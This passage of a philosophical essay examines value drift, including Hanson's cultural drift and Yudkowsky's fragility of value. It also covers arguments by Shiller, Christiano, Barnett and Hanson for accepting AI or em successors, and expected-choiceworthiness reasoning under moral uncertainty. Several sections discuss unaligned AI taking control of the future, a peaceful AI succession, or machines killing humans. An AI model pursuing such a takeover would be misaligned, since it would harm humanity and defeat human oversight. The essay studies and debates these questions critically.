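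If Millidge's explanation is right, it covers some human values much better than others. Selection among rough equals can explain why a trader keeps her word to other traders, but not why she would look after somebody who will never be able to help or harm her. Biological humans would be in that position in an economy run by much faster minds. The explanation also gives no reason to expect that idle thought would last, unless it happened to be useful, as Hanson had argued it would be for ems. Trillions of contented workers could therefore treat one another fairly without caring for the powerless or having idle thoughts.

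His argument from origins is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection gave the ancestors of whales legs, then took them away after the animals moved into the sea. Competition produced love and play in our ancestors, which shows that it can do so under similar conditions. Whether it would keep them depends on the new conditions, so his list matters more than his opening point. The list also suggests a milder remedy than a single world power. People could try to keep power fairly evenly spread, make cheating easy to detect, and give as many of the new minds as possible decent values from the start, so that these minds can combine against any that lack them. As Millidge recognised, such measures would do little against an agent that already has more power than everyone else together.

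### Hanson on too little competition

Bostrom and Alexander feared that selection would become too strong, but since 2024 Hanson has argued that selection on the shared norms of modern societies has become too weak. In his account, cultures adapt well when there are many of them, those with bad norms often fail, circumstances change slowly, and norms drift little between failures. A few centuries ago the world had thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war regularly destroyed the ones that coped badly. Today there are a few very large, increasingly similar cultures. Peace and wealth keep them alive whatever they believe, and activists change their norms quickly. Firms still fail when they make mistakes, so business methods keep improving. Hanson thinks that norms about family, religion and status now change without any such check, and that most unchecked changes will be for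 the worse.

Hanson calls this cultural drift. The term is narrower than "value drift", which also covers cases where selection itself changes values, as with the employer who copies the one worker indifferent to free evenings. Hanson is concerned with change that selection fails to correct.

Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. If women average 1.4 children and the population needs 2.1 to replace itself, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after ten generations fewer than one person remains for every fifty at the start. The idlers grew richer while their share declined, but a culture with too few children also shrinks in absolute terms. Hanson expects small, insular and very fertile religious groups such as the Amish to take its place.

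A birth rate below replacement shows that a culture's present habits cannot continue indefinitely, but not that its values have become worse. Parents who have one child rather than four may be acting on a love of leisure or learning that their grandparents shared but lacked the means to pursue. When Hanson calls values "maladaptive", he judges them by whether they help their holders persist, and somebody who rejects Land's principle has no reason to accept that as a measure of goodness. But persistence still matters to anyone who wants people in the future to enjoy idle afternoons, because those people have to exist.

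Alexander and Hanson drew different lessons from the same period of plenty. Alexander borrowed Hanson's phrase for it, "the dream time", and thought that spare resources allow us art, philosophy and love. Millidge is closer to Hanson. He thinks that when competition weakens, values mostly drift at random, and that we would like few of the results. But people have used some of their spare resources deliberately. They abolished slavery and built public libraries, and gave reasons for doing both, which suggests that these changes were not random.

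These accounts can all be partly true of one society, because selection is stronger on some things than on others. A firm that pays for idle hours may go bankrupt within a year, while a country whose norms discourage children can last for centuries. If ems arrived and their population doubled every month, selection would be strong again on almost everything, and Hanson's complaint about the present would no longer apply. Selection would then favour values that helped an em's lineage spread, and the contented worker's love of its work might do that very well.

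## Since 2016: whether successors with other values would be a loss

If selection favours minds that love work or growth, such minds may become humanity's successors, taking over its role in shaping the future. They could be machines or altered humans, and they would probably lack some of what people now value. How much this would matter depends partly on whether other valuable things keep their worth when one is lost.

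### Yudkowsky on losing a single value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that unless the future inherits human morals in reliable detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". He feared a dull future, but he did not expect people today to understand a good one. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later LessWrong post, a good future would be interesting but incomprehensible to them.

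Yudkowsky's main example was boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition could find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought that each of these minds, though it lacks just one thing, would make a future that nobody should mourn if it were lost.

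This conclusion requires that value depend on many components at once. Suppose a good future has ten components. A future that lacks one of them may keep nine-tenths of its worth if their contributions add up, but it keeps nothing if they multiply, because one factor is zero. Yudkowsky gave no formula, and he allowed that some single losses would not be fatal. But his examples work only if at least a few components combine by something like multiplication.

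Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, since many people think nothing matters in a world where nobody experiences anything. It is less plausible for boredom. If a world without boredom were worth nothing, it wouldn't matter whether somebody made the contented workers happy or left them numb, and surely it does. So the workers' world may have lost most of what makes a future good and still be worth something.

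Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst. The contented worker is conscious, but it probably has no sympathy beyond what its job requires. Whether it has boredom depends on the job, because people dislike only some kinds of repetition. According to a summary quoted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, nobody wants to get bored with breathing, but we do want to get bored with one level of a video game, even if somebody changes the colour of the pixels. By this standard, an em surgeon who meets new complications every day might lead a varied life, but an em that drafts the same contract with different names would not.

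A reader of *Value is Fragile* objected that competition would preserve boredom. Spiders and molluscs seem to tolerate monotony, while parrots and dogs suffer from it, which the reader explained by saying that long-lived animals in changing surroundings have to learn. Minds competing in a changing economy would have to learn too. But Yudkowsky distinguished exploring because it is useful from wanting novelty for its own sake. A commuter may try several routes to work for a month and then settle on the quickest. Boredom makes her walk along the river one morning even though she knows it will take longer. Competition would preserve useful exploration, which the contented worker could also do, but it gives much less reason to expect a desire for novelty itself.

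Yudkowsky also worried about values that closely resemble ours. Carlsmith reconstructed this part of the argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). If you judge children's parties by the amount of laughter, then among ten ordinary parties, the one with the most laughter is probably one of the best. But a machine that could arrange the room in any way to produce the most laughter might fill it with loudspeakers. Similarly, a slightly wrong standard may agree with the right one in familiar cases but diverge from it when something powerful searches through every possible arrangement of matter. The arrangement that scores highest by the wrong standard may be no better than one picked at random.

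Carlsmith did not think this argument was airtight, because its defenders have to explain when and why the two standards diverge. He also cited Grace's observation that a mind without boredom or consciousness differs from us in a very specific way, so Yudkowsky's examples don't show that every small difference is disastrous. The argument is strongest when one agent pursues one goal everywhere without limit, and it applies less to an employer who still has to find customers and obey laws.

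### Two cases for accepting successors

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the earth to artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to fall in love, and that they could easily leave out human faults. Evolution gave us bodies that age and minds prone to cruelty and hopeless desires because it selected for survival rather than well-being.

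Shiller's main principle is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if our choice changes who will exist. He defended it using the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit. Yet a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffered would owe their existence to the policy that hurt them. If ruining the climate is still wrong, the reason must be that we would bring about less well-being when we could have brought about more. Shiller saw no good way to accept this reason and deny that we should also choose a higher level of well-being when doing so requires little sacrifice.

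He added that almost every policy with large effects on the distant future will do some harm. If harms counted and benefits did not, nearly all such policies would be forbidden. This shows that benefits to future people must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. Shiller may not need them to count equally if the artificial lives would be far better than ours.

Shiller's proposal requires that the new lives be significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently. It also rules out forcing the change on people or asking anyone to die for it. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He did not claim that anyone should lose the right to have children, and he left open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or only "the good and decent thing".

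Critics might say that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. Shiller agreed that a life without obstacles could be meaningless, but he thought it extremely unlikely that humans have exactly the right amount of misery. He pointed out that nobody teaches children to waste money so that they will later value being solvent. If artificial creatures needed obstacles, designers could supply them. He thought that designing new creatures would probably be easier than improving human beings, whose bodies were not designed for repair. He also argued that replacing humans need not reduce diversity, because artificial minds could vary more than humans do and a few small human communities could remain.

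Shiller challenged critics to name something valuable in us that could not be replaced, and the best answer he considered was naturalness. Cohen offers another answer, that no successor can be the particular valuable thing that already exists. Shiller thought attachment to our species resembled bias in favour of one's own sex or race, but Cohen's reason does not depend on whose species it is. Cohen's reason might still be too weak to outweigh a great improvement in everybody's life, and the small communities would protect some of what he wanted to keep.

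Shiller's argument does little for the contented worker. His designers would choose traits for the creatures' own benefit, while the worker's employer chooses whatever raises output. Someone who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well may say that the employer has achieved the same result by accident. Anyone else needs to ask whether the worker's life is better than ours, and Shiller's own list of desirable traits suggests that it is not. (He also acknowledged that readers could treat the whole argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.)

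People now alive may have their own reason to want successors. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argued that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. If so, it matters how human-like the successors are. A songwriter might be glad that someone will sing her songs in a thousand years, but the contented worker would not want to hear them.

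Christiano was more cautious than Shiller. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction has no value, a good successor must produce a future at least 90 per cent as good as the one people could reach with such help. He was thinking mainly about what successors would do with other stars and galaxies, not what would happen to people on earth.

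Christiano warned against confusing care for an AI's welfare with approval of its aims, because a conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still want something worthless. He thought comparing AIs to companies was as accurate as the popular comparison to children, and he imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also expected people to be able to design machines to attract sympathy, which would make anyone who doubted the machines' aims look like a monster.

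The contented worker shows why this distinction matters, because people can owe it kindness without owing it control of the future. Making it suffer would be cruel, and its happiness may give us a reason to let it live as it likes. But if it took charge, it would fill the galaxies with work.

Christiano still thought that some unaligned minds would be good successors. If aliens were in our position, we would want them to consider our interests, which gave him a reason to consider theirs. He developed this into a scheme that he admitted was wildly impractical, in which people would simulate the evolution of a civilisation, stop it when it was slightly less mature than ours, and hand it the real world. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up one world and gain another. A selfish civilisation could accept a world without offering its own, so the simulators should first test whether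 the simulated civilisation would make a similar offer to others. The contented worker would fail this test, because it has no reason to risk its work for strangers.

One reader objected that an AI which passed such tests would share our values in the ways that matter, so accepting it would not mean accepting different values. This is partly right, because requiring more decency of successors means accepting a narrower range of values. But a mind can have decent aims of its own without trying to do what its makers want.

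He considered handing over control only as a second-best plan, because an aligned AI would let people spend more time thinking before they did anything irreversible. He guessed that good unaligned successors could recover about a quarter of the expected value that people would lose by failing to build aligned AI, but he said that further thought might move this figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

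Matthew Barnett later disputed how alien such machines would be. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggested that people dismiss them partly because they picture a machine that wants only paperclips. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he argued that machines trained on human data would probably share our social and moral concepts, and he was happy to grant them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values. But a machine could understand a moral concept without caring about what it describes, just as a con artist can understand trust very well and still abuse it.

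### Hanson's symmetry argument

Barnett's comparison with children resembles an argument Hanson has made for years. When *Value is Fragile* appeared, Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we call the outcome fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. Hanson's question can also be asked about the future, since the minds that come after us will presumably think themselves fortunate too.

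In his *Overcoming Bias* post *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson asked readers to picture a future in which people prevent AIs from ever taking control, and to compare it with the future they fear. He argued that human descendants would also come to differ from us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he urged people to let artificial descendants adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become.

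He stated the argument most fully on the day in September 2025 when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thought their reasoning would prove far too much. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Selection or training in one setting tells us little about what a mind will want in another.
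2. Joyful minds, and minds that embody anything valuable, are rare among the minds such processes could produce.
3. Selection and culture will also shape our human descendants, in settings very different from ours.
4. If the first two claims show that artificial successors will be dangerous and worthless, they show the same about our human descendants.

Hanson thought the last step absurd and concluded that the premises were flawed. He suspected that joy is common and that training tells us something about later behaviour. He also questioned whether people must get a mind's values right at the start, since they might have a long time to watch what it does and reward or discourage it.

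Readers of the piece argued about how much we can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares had used the example of sucralose, a sweetener that people enjoy although it gives them almost no energy. Falk Lieder thought such tastes were predictable, because a body with limited resources will detect food by a few simple signs, and a new substance with the same signs will register as food. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning would not have helped anyone predict poetry, chess or monasteries.

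Both points apply to the contented worker. If its employer rewards the feeling of finishing a task, the worker may come to prefer tasks that are quick to finish but not worth doing. An employer could foresee and correct that mistake, but it would be much harder to guess what a society of trillions of workers would come to care about after a thousand years.

Hanson's comparison of human and artificial descendants is also not enough on its own to support accepting the artificial ones. Someone who judges both by the same standard might conclude that both prospects are terrible. Carlsmith made this reply in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), an essay about Hanson's charge that people who fear AI are prejudiced against outsiders. Carlsmith argued that if human values would drift until our descendants created a world we would find worthless even after reflection, someone who wants the future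 to be good has a reason to seek more influence over human descendants, not a reason to worry less about machines.

That conclusion made him uncomfortable, because trying to control what later people value has an ugly history. But as in his reply to Lewis, he distinguished between influencing who will exist and altering the minds of people who already exist.

Hanson therefore has to explain why we should accept human change as well. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he favoured supporting descendants who inherit more of our features, need our help, do the least harm to other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. He thought advanced AIs would do well by these standards because they are inheriting as much of our culture as they can. The contented worker would also do well by most of them, since it inherits a human mind, harms nobody and multiplies rapidly. But likelihood of spreading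 is a poor reason to prefer one descendant to another, because winning a competition is poor evidence of goodness.

### Degree, process and violence

Critics of Hanson's comparison can argue that artificial minds could differ from us far more than later humans will. Human biology pushes every culture towards certain values, such as love of one's children, and machines need not share that bias. Hanson has heard people say that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs, but he thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes us pliable too.

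Culture has led people to worship different gods and to accept or condemn slavery, but it has not produced a people who want nothing except work. The difference in degree is therefore a good reason to expect less from machines than from human descendants, as long as human minds keep roughly their present design. That reason weakens once people can edit brains. The contented worker remembers a human childhood, yet its desires may be further from ours than those of a machine trained on human books, and someone who fears large differences should then fear the worker more.

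Others told Hanson that artificial minds would change faster. He replied that he did not see why clock time should matter rather than the number of events the changing creatures live through. Fast ems, for instance, would have plenty of time to reflect. But speed matters to people who want to take part in the discussion. The grandmother whose grandchildren are leaving her religion has years to argue with them, and they may persuade her too. She would not have that chance if forty generations passed in a year.

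Another objection is that human values have changed through a better process. Carlsmith discussed the popular test of whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make our values more like theirs. He pointed out that almost any being will be glad that nobody arranged for different beings to exist instead. If we accidentally created minds that wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad we had not interfered. A better test, which separates learning from value drift, is whether the Greeks themselves would accept the change after reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

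Hanson doubts that reason had much to do with such changes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he said they usually come at the end of a fight between factions, after which the winners tell everyone why they should be pleased, and he asked how far we can trust those stories. The question is fair, but the winners can still have good reasons, as abolitionists in the United States did when they won a war and were right about slavery.

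Hanson's account also makes it harder for him to recommend acceptance. If the Greeks would have been horrified by us even after full reflection, they are an example of people replaced by descendants whose values they would reject. Carlsmith asked why anyone should want to repeat this, and Hanson's doubts about world government do not answer that question.

The reply about process counts heavily against the contented worker, since neither copying nor editing gives anybody a reason to value leisure less. But it does not always favour humans over machines. A machine that reached its views through argument would have a better claim to our respect than a person whose views came from advertising. According to Lantz, Hanson thinks that school and cultural pressure shape children, who rebel where they can, and that a similar process could teach AIs their values. A critic answered that upbringing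 succeeds only because children's brains already limit what they learn. The contented worker began with such a brain, but its employer changed it.

The third reply is that artificial successors might kill us. As Carlsmith describes Hanson's view, AIs will fill roles designed for humans, so their makers will build them to think roughly as humans do, and laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thought Hanson moved too quickly from claiming that AIs will fit into the economy to claiming that they will have values like ours. He also doubted that laws would keep protecting humans once machines held most of the power to enforce or break them.

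A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case. The reader argued that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't because they have no common cause, and that AIs might be just as divided. Such division would make a coordinated war against humanity less likely, but it would give a weak group among strong rivals only limited protection. European empires, for example, often fought one another and still took land from the people who lived between them.

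If artificial successors are more likely to kill than our grandchildren are, that is an excellent reason to fear them more. But it is a reason to oppose killing by anyone, and it does not show that a peaceful succession would be a loss. Shiller ruled out force, Hanson's criteria favour descendants who do little harm, and the contented workers could take over without hurting anyone. A person who objects even to a peaceful succession must appeal to what the world would lack, or to a loyalty like the one Williams defended.

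### Strange descendants who do not arrive by themselves

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares much of the optimists' hope. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that he wanted humanity's children to have goals that would make him "boggle". He hoped people would build sentient machines as friends and meet aliens who challenged our ideas of what is good. He imagined an ant-like species that would kill us and lay eggs in our corpses if our defences were weaker. He thought people could be fond of such neighbours even if the neighbours didn't like them back.

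He denied that wonderful successors would come by default. He expected machines built by methods like today's to turn most of the reachable universe into a wasteland. He thought a random alien species would do much better than such machines, that unaided humans would probably do better still, and that humans helped by a friendly superintelligence would do best.

Part of Soares's reason was that a process can steer the world effectively without being conscious. He imagined a time machine that outputs random actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. The device does not think or plan, but the only history that isn't reset would contain paperclip factories, spacecraft to build more of them, and defences against anyone who might interfere. If steering the future doesn't require consciousness, we can't assume that whoever succeeds us will be conscious. Soares guessed,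 with little confidence, that the odds were two or three to one that few, rather than many, advanced alien species are sentient.

He also gave rough odds for a future in which humans never build superintelligence and never meet aliens. They imply about an 82 per cent chance of one of his two best outcomes, both at least as good as a universe of glorious human civilisations with fewer misfortunes than ours. So he trusts human descendants far more than machines, which lets him reject Hanson's comparison. His trust depended on groups always being able to leave a failing society and try a new way of life. Without that freedom, he saw a large risk that people would become stuck in a bad one.

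Soares supported his confidence by noting that people have come to care about more and more others as they have gained power and knowledge, which he saw as developing virtues they already had. Hanson, who explains much recent moral change by wealth, would find this less reassuring. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate changes in human values because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. Soares emphasised that his odds were guesses about human descendants, and they give Hanson no reason to agree.

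He called one kind of outcome "Conscious Meh", meaning a future with plenty of conscious experience that is no worse than an empty universe but worse than one full of fairly happy people like those of 2022. Someone who thinks the contented worker's happiness counts, but that its life lacks too much, could put the workers' world in this category. They could then call it a huge loss compared with what was possible, while admitting that it would be better than nothing.

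Some people hope to avoid a choice between humans and successors by merging with machines. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander doubted that this would last. He wrote that a calculator inside the head is hardly better than one in the hand, and that a real merger would require rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. He also pointed to chess, where a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but the human now adds nothing.

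The chess example applies only where people care solely about the result. Millions of people still play chess because they enjoy it. But the contented worker's employer wants only the result, and so would anyone buying work from a merged mind. A merger would therefore preserve human values only if somebody protected them for reasons other than output.

### Whether humans are alien to one another

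All these arguments treat humans as if they all had the same values. Carlsmith asked what happens if we apply the fragility argument to people. Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures included endless repetition of one perfect experience and pleasant illusions with no connection to reality, but some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome such futures. If these friends still would after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they are as dangerous to the future as a machine that maximizes paperclips.

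Small disagreements about values may also grow. Carlsmith quoted Alexander's comparison with the railway lines of the San Francisco area, which share a route for several stops and then end in towns far apart. Most moral views agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. But pursued to the limit, one of these views might lead to a universe full of drugged rats, and another to a universe full of people singing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes. Even two utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure might define it slightly differently, and each might think the other's perfect universe a waste. People who mainly want good things for themselves and their families have an older and simpler reason for conflict, which is that they want those things for different people.

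One answer is that human beings would agree if they reflected for long enough. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a defender of his approach predicted that reflection starting from his own brain would reach the same final answers as reflection starting from everybody's. He thought selfish desires would soon be satisfied, and the remaining resources could go to the welfare of others. Carlsmith regarded agreement on this scale as a convenient hypothesis that nobody had yet defended. He also asked why, if plentiful resources can make human selfishness harmless, designers could not give machines desires that are just as easily satisfied.

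Without some such agreement, the argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Each person should distrust everyone whose values differ slightly from hers, and also her own future self, whose values may change after she reads a book or falls in love. She could safely trust only her present self to rule the universe. Carlsmith said that this was not Yudkowsky's view. Carlsmith didn't accept it either, and thought many humans would produce futures far better than paperclips.

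If he is right, different values can still produce something worthwhile, and those who think value is fragile need to explain which differences would make the result worthless. Their explanation might still exclude most machines, since two humans usually have much more in common with each other than with a mind built to maximise profit. But they can't exclude a mind just because it isn't exactly like us. Carlsmith also advised against focusing on how much we would like the universe that someone would create with unlimited power. Hardly anyone would create one that everyone else liked, and people have usually managed to live together without requiring that.

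People disagree in this way about the contented worker. One person thinks trillions of happy lives would be a magnificent future, and another thinks a world without love or idle thought would be nearly empty. Both can be human, speak the same language and have thought about the question for years, so neither can win the argument by saying that human values should prevail.

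## Since 2016: how to choose under moral uncertainty

Someone who has heard both sides of this disagreement may not know which is right. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts. She may know exactly how the contented workers would live, and how many there would be, without knowing whether their world would be magnificent or nearly empty of value. People may still have to decide whether to allow such a world before anyone has settled the question.

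Someone unsure whether our present values are right has reasons both to defend them and to let them change. Changing them may correct a mistake, but if they are right, it may destroy something that nobody will afterwards want to restore.

### How likely we are to be wrong

Evan Williams (2015) argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. (He is not Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to humanity.) One of his arguments is that almost every past society did terrible things with a good conscience. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. Americans of his parents' generation grew up taking racial segregation for granted, so if our society is committing no such wrong, his own generation would have to be the first to get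 everything right.

If moral questions have right answers, societies that disagree about slavery cannot all be right. Most societies must therefore have been wrong about something, whichever of them was right. This holds even if, as a critic might object, he judges the Romans by present values, which are the ones in doubt.

His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and equally sure about prisons, world poverty, the killing of animals for food and eleven other matters. If these fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46 per cent. If they were either all correct or all mistaken, it would be 95 per cent. If no two of the mistakes could occur together, as a society cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently, it would be 25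 per cent. The exact figure therefore means little, but a person can be confident about each of her society's practices and still have good reason to doubt that they are all acceptable.

Neither argument identifies the mistake, so the love of leisure may be one of the things we have got right. Playing safe is also hard, because preventing the contented workers' world might deprive the universe of trillions of happy lives, and allowing it might fill the universe with impoverished ones. Evan Williams noted that many issues carry a risk of serious mistakes on both sides. He also rejected doing as little as possible, because people who did so would neglect any duty to make things better and would leave their children as ignorant as themselves.

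He advised preparing for an unidentified mistake by learning faster and staying flexible. He thought this might justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including lower living standards and less privacy. He admitted that those sacrifices could themselves be such mistakes.

### Why only learning counts as correction

Evan Williams thinks that people who change their practices without understanding what was wrong with the old ones are as likely to make things worse as better. That understanding distinguishes learning from value drift. A patient who hears that her doctor will reverse his diagnosis tomorrow should start doubting it today if he will do so after seeing a scan, but not if he will do so because he is drunk.

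Similarly, a forecast that our descendants will stop caring about leisure is evidence against our values only if we expect them to know or understand something that we don't. The copies of the worker who doesn't care about free evenings don't know anything about free evenings that the other ninety-nine workers didn't.

Danaher and Jeroen Hopster wrote in 2022 about future moral revolutions, meaning upheavals in moral belief and practice as large as the abolition of slavery. A person who expects such a revolution has a practical reason to prepare for it, as she would for a flood. Whether she should also start changing her moral views depends on what she thinks will cause the revolution.

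Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons why past moral change may not have come from people learning what is right. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to win wars, because those values suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other find it convenient to conform. None of these causes would necessarily favour true values in the future.

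Even where progress was real, its cause may not recur. Slaves, women and persecuted minorities made others notice injustice by protesting, striking and arguing, which chickens cannot do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagined digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain, and said that such servitude might still be bad. The contented worker is a mind of this kind, so if its world is a mistake, those best placed to report the mistake will see nothing wrong.

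### Weighing credence against stakes

The simplest way to act under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory one thinks most likely to be true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) showed that what this rule recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose a woman has 40 per cent credence, or degree of belief, in a view on which the contented workers' world is good, and 60 per cent in a view on which it is bad. Under the rule, she should oppose that world. Then she notices that the second view is really two views. On one, the world is bad because it lacks love and idle thought, and on the other, because employers seeking profit chose what the workers would desire. If she has 30 per cent credence in each, the view that the world is good becomes the one she thinks most likely. Under the rule, she should now support that world, although she is exactly as doubtful about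 it as before.

She could avoid this by choosing whichever option is most likely to be right, but that rule ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues described Charlie, who is fairly sure that only pleasure makes a life go well. He could enter a machine that would make his experiences slightly more pleasant but replace his friends and achievements with illusions. They thought he should refuse even if his belief about pleasure is true, because he would gain little if he is right and lose a great deal if he is wrong.

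They recommended choosing the option with the greatest expected choiceworthiness, at least when one can compare the stakes on different theories. The choiceworthiness of an option, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness is the average of these values, with each theory weighted by one's credence in it:

EC(*A*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × CW<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *p*<sub>2</sub> × CW<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + …

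Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the credence in the first theory, and CW<sub>1</sub>(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* according to that theory.

Economists use the same kind of average for ordinary risks, and MacAskill and colleagues argued that moral risks are no different. People can reasonably assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. The thousandth decimal digit of pi is not a matter of chance either, but somebody who has not worked it out should still pay no more than ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a seven.

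They also imagined a woman who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences a being must have to be a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

### Applying it to the contented workers

Suppose the woman has 40 per cent credence in a view on which the contented workers' world is worth +100, and 60 per cent in a view on which it is worth −100. Preventing that world is worth 0 on either view. She can also delay the decision so that people can investigate. Delaying reduces the value of the outcome by 10, but she expects that people would then have an 80 per cent chance of choosing rightly, whichever view is true.

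| Choice | If the welcoming view is true (40%) | If the condemning view is true (60%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | +100 | −100 | −20 |
| Prevent it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, then 80% chance of choosing rightly | +70 | −30 | +10 |
| Delay, then 70% chance of choosing rightly | +60 | −40 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, if people delay and the welcoming view is true, they have an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a certain loss of 10, so the expected value is 70.

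Delay is the best choice at 80 per cent accuracy even though it is a mistake on both views. If she knew which view was true, she would act at once, allowing the workers' world on the welcoming view and preventing it on the condemning view. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a woman unsure about the moral importance of chimpanzees rightly chooses an option that is slightly wrong whether or not they matter, because each alternative risks being extremely wrong.

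If the later decision is 70 per cent accurate, delay scores the same as prevention, and below that it scores worse. If the decision were no better than a coin toss, delay would score −20, the same as allowing the workers' world immediately. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime.

Value drift could make delay worse than a coin toss. Suppose that during the delay employers copy so many contented workers that the copies become the majority and are certain to vote for their own way of life. Their choice will be right only if the welcoming view is true, so delay scores −30. The woman would have done better to allow the workers' world straight away and avoid the loss from waiting.

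The example also treats prevention as final, but people who stop the workers' world this year can keep thinking about it and allow it later. Allowing it is much harder to undo, because trillions of minds that want nothing else would have to agree to change, or somebody would have to overrule them. This favours caution, but only as long as the people preventing that world remain willing to allow it.

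### Where the numbers come from

The woman's two views may not measure value in the same units. A utilitarian can say that a trillion happy lives are worth twice as much as half a trillion, and somebody who thinks a world without love is impoverished can rank it below ours. But neither theory includes a rate for converting one kind of value into the other, and the answer in the example depends on that rate. If the loss on the condemning view counted for less than two-thirds of the gain on the welcoming view, allowing the workers' world would be better than preventing it, even if her credences stayed the same.

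MacAskill and colleagues argued that such comparisons often make sense, and that when they don't, there is still a principled way to put theories on a common scale. One method is to rescale the theories so that each one's values vary by the same amount. This stops a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are bigger. But if the rescaling covered only the options in a single decision, a theory that implied the decision was trivial would have as much influence on it as one that implied it was catastrophic.

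Extreme stakes cause a related difficulty. If the woman gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which the workers' world is worth a million, that view adds 10,000 to the score for allowing it. Her other views, with 99 per cent of her credence and stakes of 100, can add or subtract at most 99. She could equally imagine a view on which the workers' world is worth minus a million. Her choice would then depend on which of the two extreme views she finds very slightly more believable, and nobody can judge such small credences reliably.

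The philosopher Brian Weatherson compared arguments of this kind to Pascal's wager, and distrusted anyone who wanted him to act on a theory just because it might be true. MacAskill and colleagues answered by citing Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They estimated that someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's conclusion should give, but someone with less than 1 per cent perhaps need not. Their example shows that the method doesn't automatically favour the most demanding view when the stakes are moderate. The example doesn't help when a theory's stakes can grow without limit, as they can for a utilitarian who counts every life in every galaxy.

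The effect of nihilism, the view that nothing matters, depends on whether it gives options a choiceworthiness of zero or no choiceworthiness at all. If the woman gives nihilism half her credence and it assigns zero to every option, the scores in her table are halved and their order stays the same. But a nihilist might say that options have no choiceworthiness. The average then includes a term with no value, so she can't calculate it for any option, however small her credence in nihilism. MacAskill's 2013 paper *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* discusses this problem. The woman could leave nihilism out of the calculation because it gives her no reason to choose one option over another, but the definition of expected choiceworthiness doesn't include that rule.

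These problems make the example's numbers an unreliable guide to what anyone should do, but the calculation still helps identify what her choice depends on. In particular, anyone who recommends waiting has to say what people will learn by waiting and how the decision-makers will remain able to act on it.

### What an antirealist is unsure about

Evan Williams wrote for moral realists and thought that an antirealist could escape his conclusion. But many antirealist views also allow that people can be wrong about value. On a view like Street's, a person may not yet know which of her values would survive reflection. A 40 per cent credence in the welcoming view would then mean a 40 per cent chance, by her estimate, that she would welcome the contented workers' world after enough thought. She can use the same table as a realist, and a delay can help her in the same way.

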